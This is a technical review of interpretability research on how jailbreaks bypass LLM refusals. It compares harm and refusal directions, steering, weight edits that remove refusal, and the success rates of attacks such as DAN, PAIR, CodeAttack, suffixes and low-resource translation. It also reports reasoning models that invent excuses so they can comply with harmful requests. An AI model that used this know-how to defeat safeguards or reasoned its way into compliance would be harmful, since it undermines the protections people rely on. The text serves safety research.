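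Zou and colleagues tested two attacks, an instruction about how to begin the reply and an optimised suffix. The model refused 99% of harmful instructions without an attack, 65% with the prescribed opening and 16% with the suffix. The accuracy of detecting harmful instructions from the model's internal states stayed above 90% under both attacks. The researchers concluded that the model still represented the harm and that something else must explain why it complied.

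Ball and colleagues thought that other jailbreaks might well lower the harm signal. In a study published at the EACL conference in March 2026, they tested 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful requests on four models: Vicuna 7B, Vicuna 13B, Qwen1.5 14B Chat and MPT 7B Chat. Most of the jailbreaks come from Wei and colleagues. Ball and colleagues left out Base64 and multi-turn attacks, and added requests in Italian, requests split into pieces and optimised suffixes.

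To build a harmfulness vector, researchers asked ChatGPT to rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with most of the same words and the same sentence structure. They subtracted the mean activation on the harmless versions from the mean activation on the harmful ones, using a middle layer and the token that closes the user's turn. Adding this vector to the activations on harmless prompts made the models refuse them. For each successful jailbreak, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the harmfulness vector and the model's activation vector at every token.

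In Ball and colleagues' example of a harmful request without a jailbreak, the similarity starts low, rises steeply towards the end of the request, stays high as the refusal begins and then declines. With a jailbreak, the similarity at the end of the prompt was clearly lower in most models. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. They also found that the jailbreak vector from one attack can stop other attacks.

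However, larger drops did not correspond to higher attack success rates. Two attacks tended to lower the similarity most. One hides the request among unrelated tasks, and it succeeded on 79% of requests on Vicuna 13B. The other asks for the answer as part of a set of writing exercises, and it succeeded on 33%. The best attack on that model succeeded on 97%. On Qwen1.5 14B, a persona attack lowered the similarity relatively little and still succeeded on 97% of requests. A drop past some threshold might be enough, in which case any further drop would make no difference. Ball and colleagues instead suggest that some jailbreaks work because the model represents the harm without triggering a refusal, or because its training to follow instructions outweighs its training to refuse.

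Their averages include only successful jailbreaks, not failed attempts that used the same attacks, so they cannot show whether the drop distinguishes success from failure.

The two studies may also conflict less than they seem to, because they compare different things. Zou and colleagues asked whether harmful instructions remain distinguishable from harmless ones. Ball and colleagues asked whether a harmful request has a lower harm signal with a jailbreak than without one. Suppose the harm signal averages 5 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, and an attack lowers both by 3. The averages become 2 and −2, so the two sets are as far apart as before, but the harmful requests are now close to the normal level for harmless ones. In their steering tests, Zou and colleagues added the attacks to harmless instructions as well. If they also did this when they measured accuracy, accuracy could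 have stayed high despite a large drop in the harm signal.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier studies often mistook a refusal signal for a harm signal because of the token they measured. In Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B, they compared the internal states at the last token of the user's message with those at the last token marking the start of the answer.

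They began by removing the answer-start tokens from the prompt, which made the models refuse fewer of the harmful requests in AdvBench.

| Model | Refusal rate with answer-start tokens | Refusal rate without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

The models therefore seem to form much of the refusal signal while they process the answer-start tokens. A prompt without these tokens also has a format the models rarely saw in training, which may account for some of the fall.

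The next step was to find out what the vectors at each token encode. For each layer, Zhao and colleagues computed the average vector of harmful requests that the model had refused, m_harmful, and the average vector of harmless requests that it had answered, m_harmless. They then scored any other request x by

s(x) = cos(x, m_harmful) − cos(x, m_harmless)

A positive score means that the request is closer to the refused harmful requests. To test whether the score measures harm or refusal, Zhao and colleagues applied it to harmful requests that the model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused, such as questions about strangling options, a kind of financial trade.

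In all three models, at the last token of the message, the harmful requests that the model had answered were on average closer to the harmful group, and the harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless group. At the last answer-start token, the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model had refused them, regardless of harm. The reversal was visible from the early layers on in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. The vectors therefore vary mainly with harm at the end of the message and mainly with refusal at the end of the answer-start tokens.

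In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction from the message token and the refusal direction from the answer-start token have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of harmless requests when the harmfulness direction was added, and up to 100% when the refusal direction was added. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in Llama 2 and Qwen2. Since either direction can produce refusals, this kind of steering does not show whether the two directions encode different things.

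The reply-inversion test separates a model's inclination to refuse from its representation of harm. The researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Making the model more inclined to refuse should therefore push it towards "No", which usually opens a refusal, while making it represent more harm should push it towards "Certainly", which usually opens a helpful reply.

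For harmless requests, the model normally answered "No". It began to answer "Certainly" when the researchers added the harmfulness direction, but generally still answered "No" when they added the refusal direction. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Other models and other wordings of the question gave similar results.

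This is the study's strongest evidence that the two directions are different, because it comes from changing the model's internal state, and because a direction that only encouraged refusal would have pushed the answers the other way. But the model is explicitly asked about harm in this test, so the result doesn't show that it uses the harmfulness direction the same way when it isn't asked.

Zhao and colleagues then applied the scores to successful jailbreaks, which used optimised suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates with a slot for the request. They averaged s over all layers to give each prompt one harm score from the message token and one refusal score from the answer-start token. Suffixes and templates generally produced negative refusal scores, while the harm score sometimes stayed high. Some persuasive prompts had negative harm scores, meaning the model represented them as harmless.

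The table shows the percentage of prompts from each type of attack that a classifier called harmful. The classifier calls a prompt harmful when the prompt's harm score is positive.

| Prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful suffix attacks | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Successful persuasion attacks | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| Successful template attacks | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
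| Plain harmful requests that the model answered | 93.9 | 59.3 | 54.6 |

The suffix results fit refusal suppression well. In a suffix attack the message ends with the suffix, so the harm information must have reached a token beyond the added text. The persuasion results are mixed, because a quarter to more than half of the successful prompts had a harm score in the harmless range. This may be due more to the rewording, which can remove the signs of harm from the text, than to a failure of the model. Llama Guard 3, Meta's separate model for detecting harmful prompts, caught only 0% to 17.8% of the same persuasive prompts.

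Llama 3 and Qwen2 answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak, and the harm score was negative for over 40% of those requests (last row of the table). This weakens the general claim. On average, these models represent the harm in requests they wrongly answer, but in many individual cases they don't.

The controls are also incomplete. The classifier was correct on 78.5% to 100% of the harmless requests that the model had refused, so it doesn't simply call everything harmful. But Zhao and colleagues report no results for harmless requests inside jailbreak templates. Such templates often talk about rules, danger or ethics, so some of the harm score may come from the template and not from the request. Testing matched harmless requests inside the same templates, as Chowdhury and colleagues do in their role-play study, would show whether it does.

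Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models until they answered harmful requests. The models largely stopped refusing, but their harm scores hardly changed, so a high harm score is not enough to make a model refuse. The researchers describe their work as an existence proof that harmfulness and refusal are separable concepts, and note that they tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Three attacks with different effects

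*HARC* (July 2026), which also proposes a training method, measures harm at the last token of the message and refusal at the last answer-start token for three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. DAN gives the model a persona. PAIR uses a second language model to reword the request until the target answers it. CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task. The table covers successful jailbreaks of Llama at layer 27, where the harm and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular.

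| Prompt | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High |
| DAN | High | Low |
| PAIR | Negative | High |
| CodeAttack | Near the level of harmless prompts | Near the level of harmless prompts |

DAN fits refusal suppression, and CodeAttack fits harmfulness suppression. If the measurement is right, PAIR's prompts produce a refusal signal without a harm signal, and the model complies anyway. PAIR therefore fits neither explanation, because under both, the refusal signal should be weak. It also doesn't fit competing computation, in which the harm signal should stay high.

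The harm signal for PAIR was negative in nearly all layers of Llama, and lowest in the first few and last few layers. *HARC* attributes this to rewording that makes the request resemble educational or safety-minded text. In the first few layers, though, a vector mostly reflects the token itself and nearby text, so the low values there probably have more to do with wording than with a judgement about harm.

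The three patterns that were clear in the other model were only partly visible in Qwen. CodeAttack again overlapped with harmless prompts, but DAN and PAIR both had moderate to high signals on both directions in the main comparison. In the layer-by-layer results, PAIR still had a negative harm signal, mostly in the early and late layers.

*HARC* also measured the signals after the model had begun to answer, using two new directions built from vectors averaged over the first 32 tokens of the reply. The harm direction is the difference between harmful and harmless answers, and the refusal direction is the difference between refusals and harmful answers. In the answers that DAN and PAIR produced, both signals recovered to about the same strength as in replies to plain harmful requests. In answers to CodeAttack they were weaker but still distinguishable from those in harmless answers. *HARC*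 concludes that the model represents the harm in what it is writing, but too late to change its response.

This fits the finding of Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of the reply, since a signal that appears later would have little trained behaviour to trigger. But the comparison between attacks uses the token where each group of prompts had its highest signal, so it shows the peak and not the typical level. Oddly, compliant answers also score high on a direction made by subtracting compliant answers from refusals. The two reply directions have a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27 in Qwen, compared with 0.27 in Llama, so the return of both signals in Qwen may largely be one change measured twice.

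### Changes while the model writes

In *JailbreakScope* (USENIX Security 2026), He, Wang and colleagues follow jailbreaks through the whole reply. They trained probes to separate harmful prompts from safe ones in five Llama and Vicuna models, and applied the probes to seven attacks. They used three kinds of probe so that the results would not depend on one design. In Llama 2 7B, all three were close to 99% accurate from about the tenth layer on.

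In roughly the first ten layers, the probes gave most of the attacks a high probability of being safe. He and colleagues take this as a sign that jailbreaks in general deceive the model about harm. This is weak evidence, because the probes in Llama 2 7B became highly accurate only at about the tenth layer. The attacks differ in the later layers, which are more informative. In Llama 2 7B, the probes classified three attacks as safe in every layer. These attacks wrap the request in layered fiction or a structured task such as code. The probes classified PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts through repeated changes, as harmful in the final layers, even though these jailbreaks succeeded.

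He and colleagues also converted each layer's vectors into the words the model would most likely produce from them. For a PAIR prompt, these were refusal words from the middle layers to the last, with no agreement words. This is consistent with the strong refusal signal that *HARC* measured for PAIR at the answer-start tokens.

The replies suggest how such a prompt can still succeed. Some successful jailbreaks get a direct answer, while others get a refusal followed by harmful content. For the same amount of change in the model components that promote refusal or agreement, the probes gave prompts in the second group a lower probability of being safe. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal signal was strong during the first few tokens, and the model began to answer when it faded. In one layered-fiction attack, the signals resembled those for a safe prompt throughout. A strong refusal signal at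 the answer-start tokens would be expected if some of PAIR's successes in *HARC* also began with a refusal, but *HARC* does not report whether they did.

A study that measured only the answer-start tokens would find the refusal signal intact in the AutoDAN example and miss its later loss. Competing computation is a natural explanation for attacks like this, because the model starts to refuse and something else then overrides the refusal. However, these are single examples, and He and colleagues don't report how often each pattern occurs under each attack.

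The harm signal can also change while a model reasons. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied open-weight models that had been further trained on mathematical or code reasoning. The models answered fewer than 5% of harmful requests from a public benchmark before this training and 60% to 95% afterwards. Nobody changed the prompts, so these are not jailbreaks in the usual sense. In 20% to 60% of the unsafe cases, the model's written reasoning contained sentences that excused the request, for example by assuming that the user was a security professional.

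The models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe when Yong and Bach asked them whether each one was safe. In more than 85% of the cases where a model made such excuses, it also noted the harm in its reasoning. So the training had not removed the models' ability to recognise harm.

The researchers then built two directions, one for compliance and one for perceived harmfulness. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 100 questions from a set designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, with contrasting instructions to comply or refuse, or to call the question safe or unsafe. For each pair of instructions, they averaged the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the reply and took the difference. They applied both directions to s1.1-7B, a reasoning model trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, s1.1-7B already had a strongly positive compliance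 signal, whereas the original model had a strongly negative one.

Yong and Bach tracked perceived harmfulness and compliance sentence by sentence as the model reasoned about a request for extremist propaganda. They report that perceived harmfulness fell and compliance rose when the model wrote that the user might be curious or might be a researcher. Adding the harmfulness direction after such a sentence could bring back refusal, which is better evidence than the readings alone. This analysis covers only one request, and its description of the signal is confusing because they treat negative values as recognition of harm, then call a move towards zero a decrease in perceived harm.

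If the account is right, the reasoning model's own text gradually has the same effect as a persuasive user's rewording of the prompt. The harm signal is present early and weakens later, whereas in *HARC* it is weak at first for some attacks and recovers during the answer. The general training and the written excuses also seem to contribute separately to compliance, since it was already high before the first sentence of reasoning.

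### Requests in other languages

Translation is a good test of harmfulness suppression because a translated request keeps its meaning but may look little like the examples in safety training. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (*Minionese*, 2026) translated 385 harmful requests from AdvBench into 17 languages besides English and made a matched harmless version of each. They grouped the languages into four tiers by the amount of training data available, and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

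On Llama, the average attack success rate of plain translation rose from about 8% in the first tier of languages, which includes English, Spanish and Chinese, to over 70% in the two lowest tiers. The rate was 100% for Yoruba and 97% for Zulu. These rates count every coherent reply that isn't a refusal as a success, so they probably include some harmless misunderstandings.

Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate probe to detect harm in each language. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.85 for languages in the first three tiers, even though models often complied with requests in third-tier languages such as Swahili. For Yoruba and Zulu, in the lowest tier, the probes approached chance in the late layers. Information about harm is therefore still available in most languages but largely missing in a few of those with the least data.

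To explain why models comply in the third tier, the researchers compared the set of directions that encodes harm in each language with the set for English. They measured the angle between the two sets, which is zero if they share a direction and 90 degrees if every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. For the lowest tier, the angle was about 85 to 90 degrees. They propose that the model represents the harm along directions that contribute too little to the refusal direction, so the refusal signal stays below the level needed for a refusal.

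But even first-tier languages had angles of 40 to 65 degrees, and the models mostly refused in those languages, so refusals can work despite some misalignment. Across languages, the strengths of the harm and refusal signals were negatively correlated in Aya (−0.79) and Llama (−0.68) but positively correlated in Qwen (0.53).

Ifebi and colleagues classified the failures by layer and language and found that most were mixed, with both the harm signal and the refusal signal weaker than normal. They found no case in which a full harm signal failed to produce refusal. DAN and optimised suffixes did produce such cases, but unlike translation, they add a persona or other competing text to the request. The evidence for pure refusal suppression therefore comes from attacks that add text around the request, while translation seems to weaken the harm signal as well.

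### Why the measurements disagree

The studies use the word "harmfulness" for signals that they measured in different places and built from different prompts.

| Study | Where it measured harm | Harmless prompts for comparison | Harm signal in successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | Token that closes the user's turn | Rewritten versions of the harmful requests | Lower under most attacks |
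| Zhao and colleagues | Last token of the message | General instructions and harmless questions with alarming words | High for suffixes, mixed for persuasion and templates |
| *HARC* | Last token of the message | General chat prompts | High for DAN, low for PAIR and CodeAttack |
| He and colleagues | Last token of the prompt | Safe prompts paired with harmful ones | Low for some attacks, high for others |
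| Ifebi and colleagues | Mainly the last answer-start token | Rewritten versions of the harmful requests | Readable except in the lowest-resource languages |

Token position explains part of the disagreement. Ball and colleagues used a token that comes after the request, where Zhao and colleagues found that vectors vary mainly with refusal. A successful jailbreak gets an answer by definition, so a low signal there may show only that the model is about to answer. When Ball and colleagues repeated their analysis with their second vector, averaged over all the prompt's tokens, the drops shrank in every model except MPT 7B but did not disappear. This suggests that part of the original drop was a loss of the refusal signal. The second analysis seems to have changed only how they built the vector, not the token at which they compared it with the jailbreaks, so it does not fully answer the objection.

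The probes of He and colleagues have the same problem. When the researchers translated the probes' directions into words, two of the three kinds of probe gave words such as "Sure" at the safe end and "cannot" and "Sorry" at the harmful end. The researchers take this as confirmation that the probes detect safety, but it is at least as good a sign that they detect whether the model is going to refuse.

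However, the last answer-start token also carries information about harm, even if refusal accounts for most of the variation there. Ifebi and colleagues trained their probes at that token, and the probes could still detect harm in languages in which the models often complied.

The choice of harmless prompts can also affect the readings. Zou and colleagues and *HARC* took their harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets, which also differ in style. AdvBench consists of short commands, while the chat datasets contain more varied conversation. A direction that partly encodes this difference in style should give high readings for attacks that leave the original command intact, such as suffixes and persona prompts, and low readings for attacks that rewrite the request, such as PAIR. *HARC* found this pattern, but we would expect the same pattern if rewriting really did hide the harm,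 so these studies don't show which explanation is correct.

Ball and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using matched rewrites, and still found lower signals for attacks that keep the request word for word. This makes their result more credible on this point, though Zhao and colleagues chose a better token to measure. None of the studies combines matched prompts, a measurement at the end of the message, and harmless requests inside the same jailbreak wrappers.

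The kinds of harm in the comparison set can also affect the result. Zhao and colleagues computed separate refusal and harmfulness directions for different risk categories. In Qwen2, the refusal direction for hate and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with those of the other categories, but the corresponding average for the harmfulness directions was only 0.6. A single harmfulness direction averaged over many categories may therefore miss harm of a kind rare in the set, and a researcher could mistake that failure for suppression by the attack.

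### Correlation and cause

Even a perfectly accurate measurement of the harm signal would not show what caused a jailbreak, because an attack changes many things in the model at once. A fictional frame, for instance, may lower the harm signal and separately strengthen the tendency to continue the story. If the second effect produces the answer, the lower harm signal is a side effect, but the measurement would be the same as if it were the cause. Ball and colleagues call their own evidence correlational for this reason.

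A similar objection applies to a high signal, because the model may not use the information that a probe finds. Ifebi and colleagues, for example, trained each probe on the language it was used for, but the model has to refuse with whatever mechanism its mostly English safety training produced. Accurate probes, as He and colleagues also warn, do not show that the model relies on the same boundary when it refuses.

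They also report correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between how safe a jailbreak scored on the probes and how far it had shifted the components that promote refusal or agreement. But they identified those components using words chosen with the probe's direction, so the two measurements partly track the same thing.

The readings can still rule out some explanations. If a harm signal is still present at the end of a suffix, that counts against complete harmfulness suppression for that prompt, whatever made the model answer. A weakened signal doesn't establish whether the drop explains the answer, because the reading doesn't show how much of the signal the model needs in order to refuse.

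## Evidence from steering and removing directions

Researchers can test whether a model uses a signal by editing that signal while the model runs and checking whether the behaviour changes. Most experiments of this kind build on the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024.

### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference between its mean activations on the two sets at every layer and answer-start token. Each difference was a candidate vector, which they tested on 64 more instructions. They looked for the vector that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, with little effect on other behaviour.

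The researchers then tested the chosen vector on instructions they had not used to select it. Before any edit, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. When the researchers removed the direction at every layer and token, the models refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. In a test on 100 harmless instructions, adding the vector at a single layer made the models start refusing. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous.

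Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary for refusal, in that the models rarely refuse without it, and sufficient, in that adding it makes them refuse even harmless requests.

They also made the removal permanent by editing the models' weights, which has the same mathematical effect as ablating the direction during every run. They tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without the default system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation). The table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer.

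| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Without the refusal direction, the Qwen models answered most harmful requests with or without their system prompts, but Llama 2 70B still gave almost no harmful answers when it had its system prompt. That prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, so the model may be able to refuse by following them, without using the direction. Arditi and colleagues report that the prompt's wording does not fully explain the gap, and suggest that the two families may respond differently to system prompts in general. Whatever the reason, the direction does not account for all of Llama 2's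 refusals.

An edit could also stop refusals by damaging the model, so Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models' general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell in every family, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. They point out that TruthfulQA covers subjects such as conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse to discuss.

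Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof. The result may not hold for larger or proprietary models, and they chose the direction using rules of thumb that are probably not the best available. They also say it is unclear what the direction represents, since a direction that controls refusal could represent harm or danger instead. Zhao and colleagues later addressed this doubt by comparing separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Arditi and colleagues tested jailbreaks only in a small study, where one optimised suffix suppressed the refusal direction in the smallest Qwen model.

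### More than one refusal direction

A difference in means always gives one vector for each layer and token, so finding one refusal direction this way doesn't show that there is only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

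Removing a direction found by optimisation stopped refusals about as well as removing the difference in means, and it lowered TruthfulQA scores less. In Gemma 2 2B, the score was 55.8 without any edit, 47.8 after removing the difference in means and 51.4 after removing the optimised direction. Across seven models, the drop was 40% smaller on average with the optimised direction. So the difference in means seems to contain something besides refusal, and the drop in TruthfulQA scores is not entirely caused by refusing less.

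The researchers then looked for whole regions of refusal directions. They optimised a set of perpendicular vectors b_1 to b_N so that every combination

r = λ_1 b_1 + ... + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

would control refusal. Such a region is called a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As they increased the number of dimensions, more of the sampled directions had weak effects, and this happened sooner in smaller models.

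All the directions in a cone might still be different ways of disrupting one mechanism. Perpendicular directions can interact, because later layers compute new values from everything in the residual stream. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter test than perpendicularity, called representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the other and the model's activations unchanged at every layer.

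Several directions in each model came close to meeting this condition while still controlling refusal, though each new one had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together produced more harmful answers than removing any one alone, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference in means. This is good evidence that refusal has several partly separate components, at least in that model.

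Directions found by optimisation are weaker evidence about what the model normally does, because they can control refusal whether or not ordinary prompts use them. The researchers also trained every direction towards the same target answers, which they had generated by removing the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

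Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether a prompt could affect one of these independent directions by optimising suffixes both to get an answer and to suppress that direction. The suffixes suppressed it strongly and succeeded on 36% of requests, about as often as removing the direction directly. So a prompt can work through a refusal direction other than the usual one. But because these suffixes were optimised to suppress this direction, the result does not show that role-play prompts, or suffixes made without this aim, do the same.

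In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) made 11 sets of prompts that a model should decline, might decline or wrongly declines, grouped by the reason for refusing. Some concerned crime or hate speech, while others were incomplete, asked for something the model could not do, or treated it as a person. One set contained harmless questions that sound dangerous. They computed a refusal direction for each set in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

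The cosine similarities between these directions in Gemma 2 9B were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. The safety directions resembled one another more than they resembled the directions for incomplete or impossible requests. However, adding any of the directions to the residual stream had nearly the same effect on the refusal rate. On a test set of 200 prompts, half of which deserved a refusal, Gemma 2 9B refused 92% to 100% of the prompts that deserved it and 93% to 100% of the others, depending on the direction. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of refusal. Adding the direction from prompts that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, and adding the one from incomplete requests made it reply with brief confusion.

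At these strengths the model refuses almost everything, so different mechanisms could produce the same rates. Joad and colleagues also report a similar trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals as they varied the strength, which is better evidence of a common effect.

Removing the directions distinguished them more clearly. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model correctly refused before one direction was removed but no longer refused afterward.

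| Source of the removed direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety prompts | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Crime | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Harmless questions that sound dangerous | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Most directions transferred poorly to the pooled test prompts, but the direction from the mixture transferred well. This is plausibly because averaging over many kinds of refusal cancels what is particular to each kind and keeps what they share. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features common to all 11 sets and many others specific to a few, which is consistent with this explanation.

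The low figures for general safety prompts are surprising, because Arditi and colleagues stopped most refusals in similar models using a direction of this kind, and Joad and colleagues describe safety refusals as collapsing when they removed it. The pooled prompts include many refusals unrelated to safety, which may explain part of the difference. Joad and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and they say they use these edits to test whether the directions are relevant to refusal, not to establish that the directions mediate it.

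Together, the two studies suggest that refusal has a large common component and several smaller ones. An attack could then work by weakening the common component, or by weakening one of the smaller ones just enough for the model to answer. Evidence that one direction controls refusal does not show which of these happens.

### One attack's vector against the others

Ball and colleagues tested the idea of a shared jailbreak direction. Their jailbreak vectors mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. They then took prompts on which an attack had succeeded and, while the model ran, subtracted the vector derived from a different type of attack. The success rate fell from 100% to a few per cent in most cases. Subtracting a random vector left it at 57% to 71%.

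The vectors from two attacks were less effective. One asks for an encyclopaedia article, and the other hides the request among unrelated tasks. In the reverse experiment, Ball and colleagues added jailbreak vectors to harmful requests that contained no attack, and this also led to harmful answers.

The shared-direction explanation predicts this result. Random vectors also stopped about 30% to 40% of the jailbreaks, so part of the effect comes from merely disturbing the model. But roughly 60% of the jailbreaks still worked with random vectors, compared with a few per cent with the jailbreak vectors, so whatever the jailbreak vectors have in common affects whether the model answers.

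But they would have something in common even if the attacks worked in entirely different ways. A jailbreak vector is the difference between prompts that the model often answers and prompts that it refuses, so it should always include a loss of the refusal signal. Suppose that each vector consists of this loss, with length a, and a second part with length b that is unique to the attack and perpendicular to everything else. The cosine similarity between any two jailbreak vectors is then

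cos = a² / (a² + b²)

which is 0.5 when a and b are equal. Similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 are therefore compatible with attacks that share nothing except the result that the model doesn't refuse. Subtracting one attack's vector would also stop the others in this case, because it would add the refusal signal back.

Ball and colleagues treat cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 as a sign of a common mechanism, while Joad and colleagues treat the same range as evidence that their refusal directions are distinct. Both interpretations are reasonable. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so 0.5 is far from chance. But if two vectors have a similarity of 0.5, only a quarter of the squared length of one lies along the other.

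Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found less in common between attacks. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, and trained probes on the last token of each prompt to predict whether the attack would succeed on five open-weight models. The probes' accuracy ranged from about 70% to over 80% on attack methods seen in training. When the researchers left out one method at a time and tested the probes on it, average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, where the probes transferred better.

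Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. However, a probe can fail to transfer to new attacks even when a shared feature exists. If some attacks in the training set succeed far more often than others, a probe can score well by recognising the attack, which doesn't help it predict whether a new attack will succeed. Kirch and colleagues accept that there may be universal features their probes could not find.

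They also used the probes to choose edits that made the models more or less likely to answer. Edits from a small non-linear network had larger and more reliable effects than edits along the single direction of a linear probe. This suggests that a single direction leaves out something that affects whether an attack succeeds. The finding is compatible with Ball and colleagues' result, since a shared direction could be one part of a more complicated difference.

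### What refusal steering changes inside the model

Different vectors that have the same effect on refusal may all feed into the same later computation. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) examined this possibility in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They treated each model as a network of connections from the output of one component, such as an MLP, to the input of a later one. For a given steering vector, they estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in the model's reply. They then kept the steered values on only the most important connections and reset the rest to their unsteered values.

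About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the steering effect. In the two smaller models, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other refusal vectors, obtained by training instead of by subtracting averages. The three vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their important connections overlapped by around 90% or more. The connections identified for one vector also carried the effect of the others, whereas a random set twice as large recovered less than 10%.

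Vectors that point in rather different directions can therefore change refusal through nearly the same connections. This suggests another reason why one attack's vector might stop other attacks. The attacks could have different causes but depend on the same late stage of the refusal computation, so any vector that affects that stage strongly enough would work. However, the study applied steering vectors at one layer and did not test jailbreak prompts.

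Cheng and colleagues also asked how steering passes through attention. Besides the weights, which determine where a head takes information from, each head computes a value vector for every token, which determines what the head copies. Its output at token n is

output(n) = sum over all i up to n of weight(n, i) × value(i)

An attention head sums value vectors, weighted by its attention weights, and then applies a fixed linear transformation. Holding the attention weights at their unsteered values while steering the models reduced the steering effect by only 8.83% on average. Holding the value vectors at their unsteered values instead reduced it by 64%. Refusal steering therefore works mostly by changing the content that heads copy, and depends little on changes in which tokens they attend to.

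If an optimised suffix works by attention hijacking, it suppresses refusal through a mechanism that steering barely uses, even if the model ends up in a similar state. This difference arises partly because the researchers add the steering vector to every token, so attention heads don't need to attend to different tokens. The experiment still shows that success in steering refusal is weak evidence of how a prompt suppresses it.

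### Random and unrelated vectors

An edit to the refusal direction is informative only if other edits of the same size don't have the same effect. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and tested the models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They also steered Llama 3.1 8B with sparse-autoencoder features, many of which represented harmless concepts. A separate model judged the replies and counted incoherent ones as safe, so they could not inflate the compliance rate.

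The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel* reported that random steering raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and prompt, and that steering with features raised it by a further 2 to 4 percentage points. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version gives a lower range of 1% to 13% and describes the features as comparable to random vectors. The later figures seem the better guide, but they still mean that some refusals fail after an edit that has no connection to harm or refusal.

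The random vectors were large, between 0.75 and 2 times as long as the average residual-stream vector at the same layer. But in a 4,096-dimensional model, even a random vector twice the average length would typically shift the activations along any chosen direction, including the refusal direction, by only about 3% of the average length. Random steering therefore probably weakens refusal by disrupting later processing, not by removing the refusal direction. The features that worked on one request also tended not to work on others, which would be odd if they all acted on a common refusal signal.

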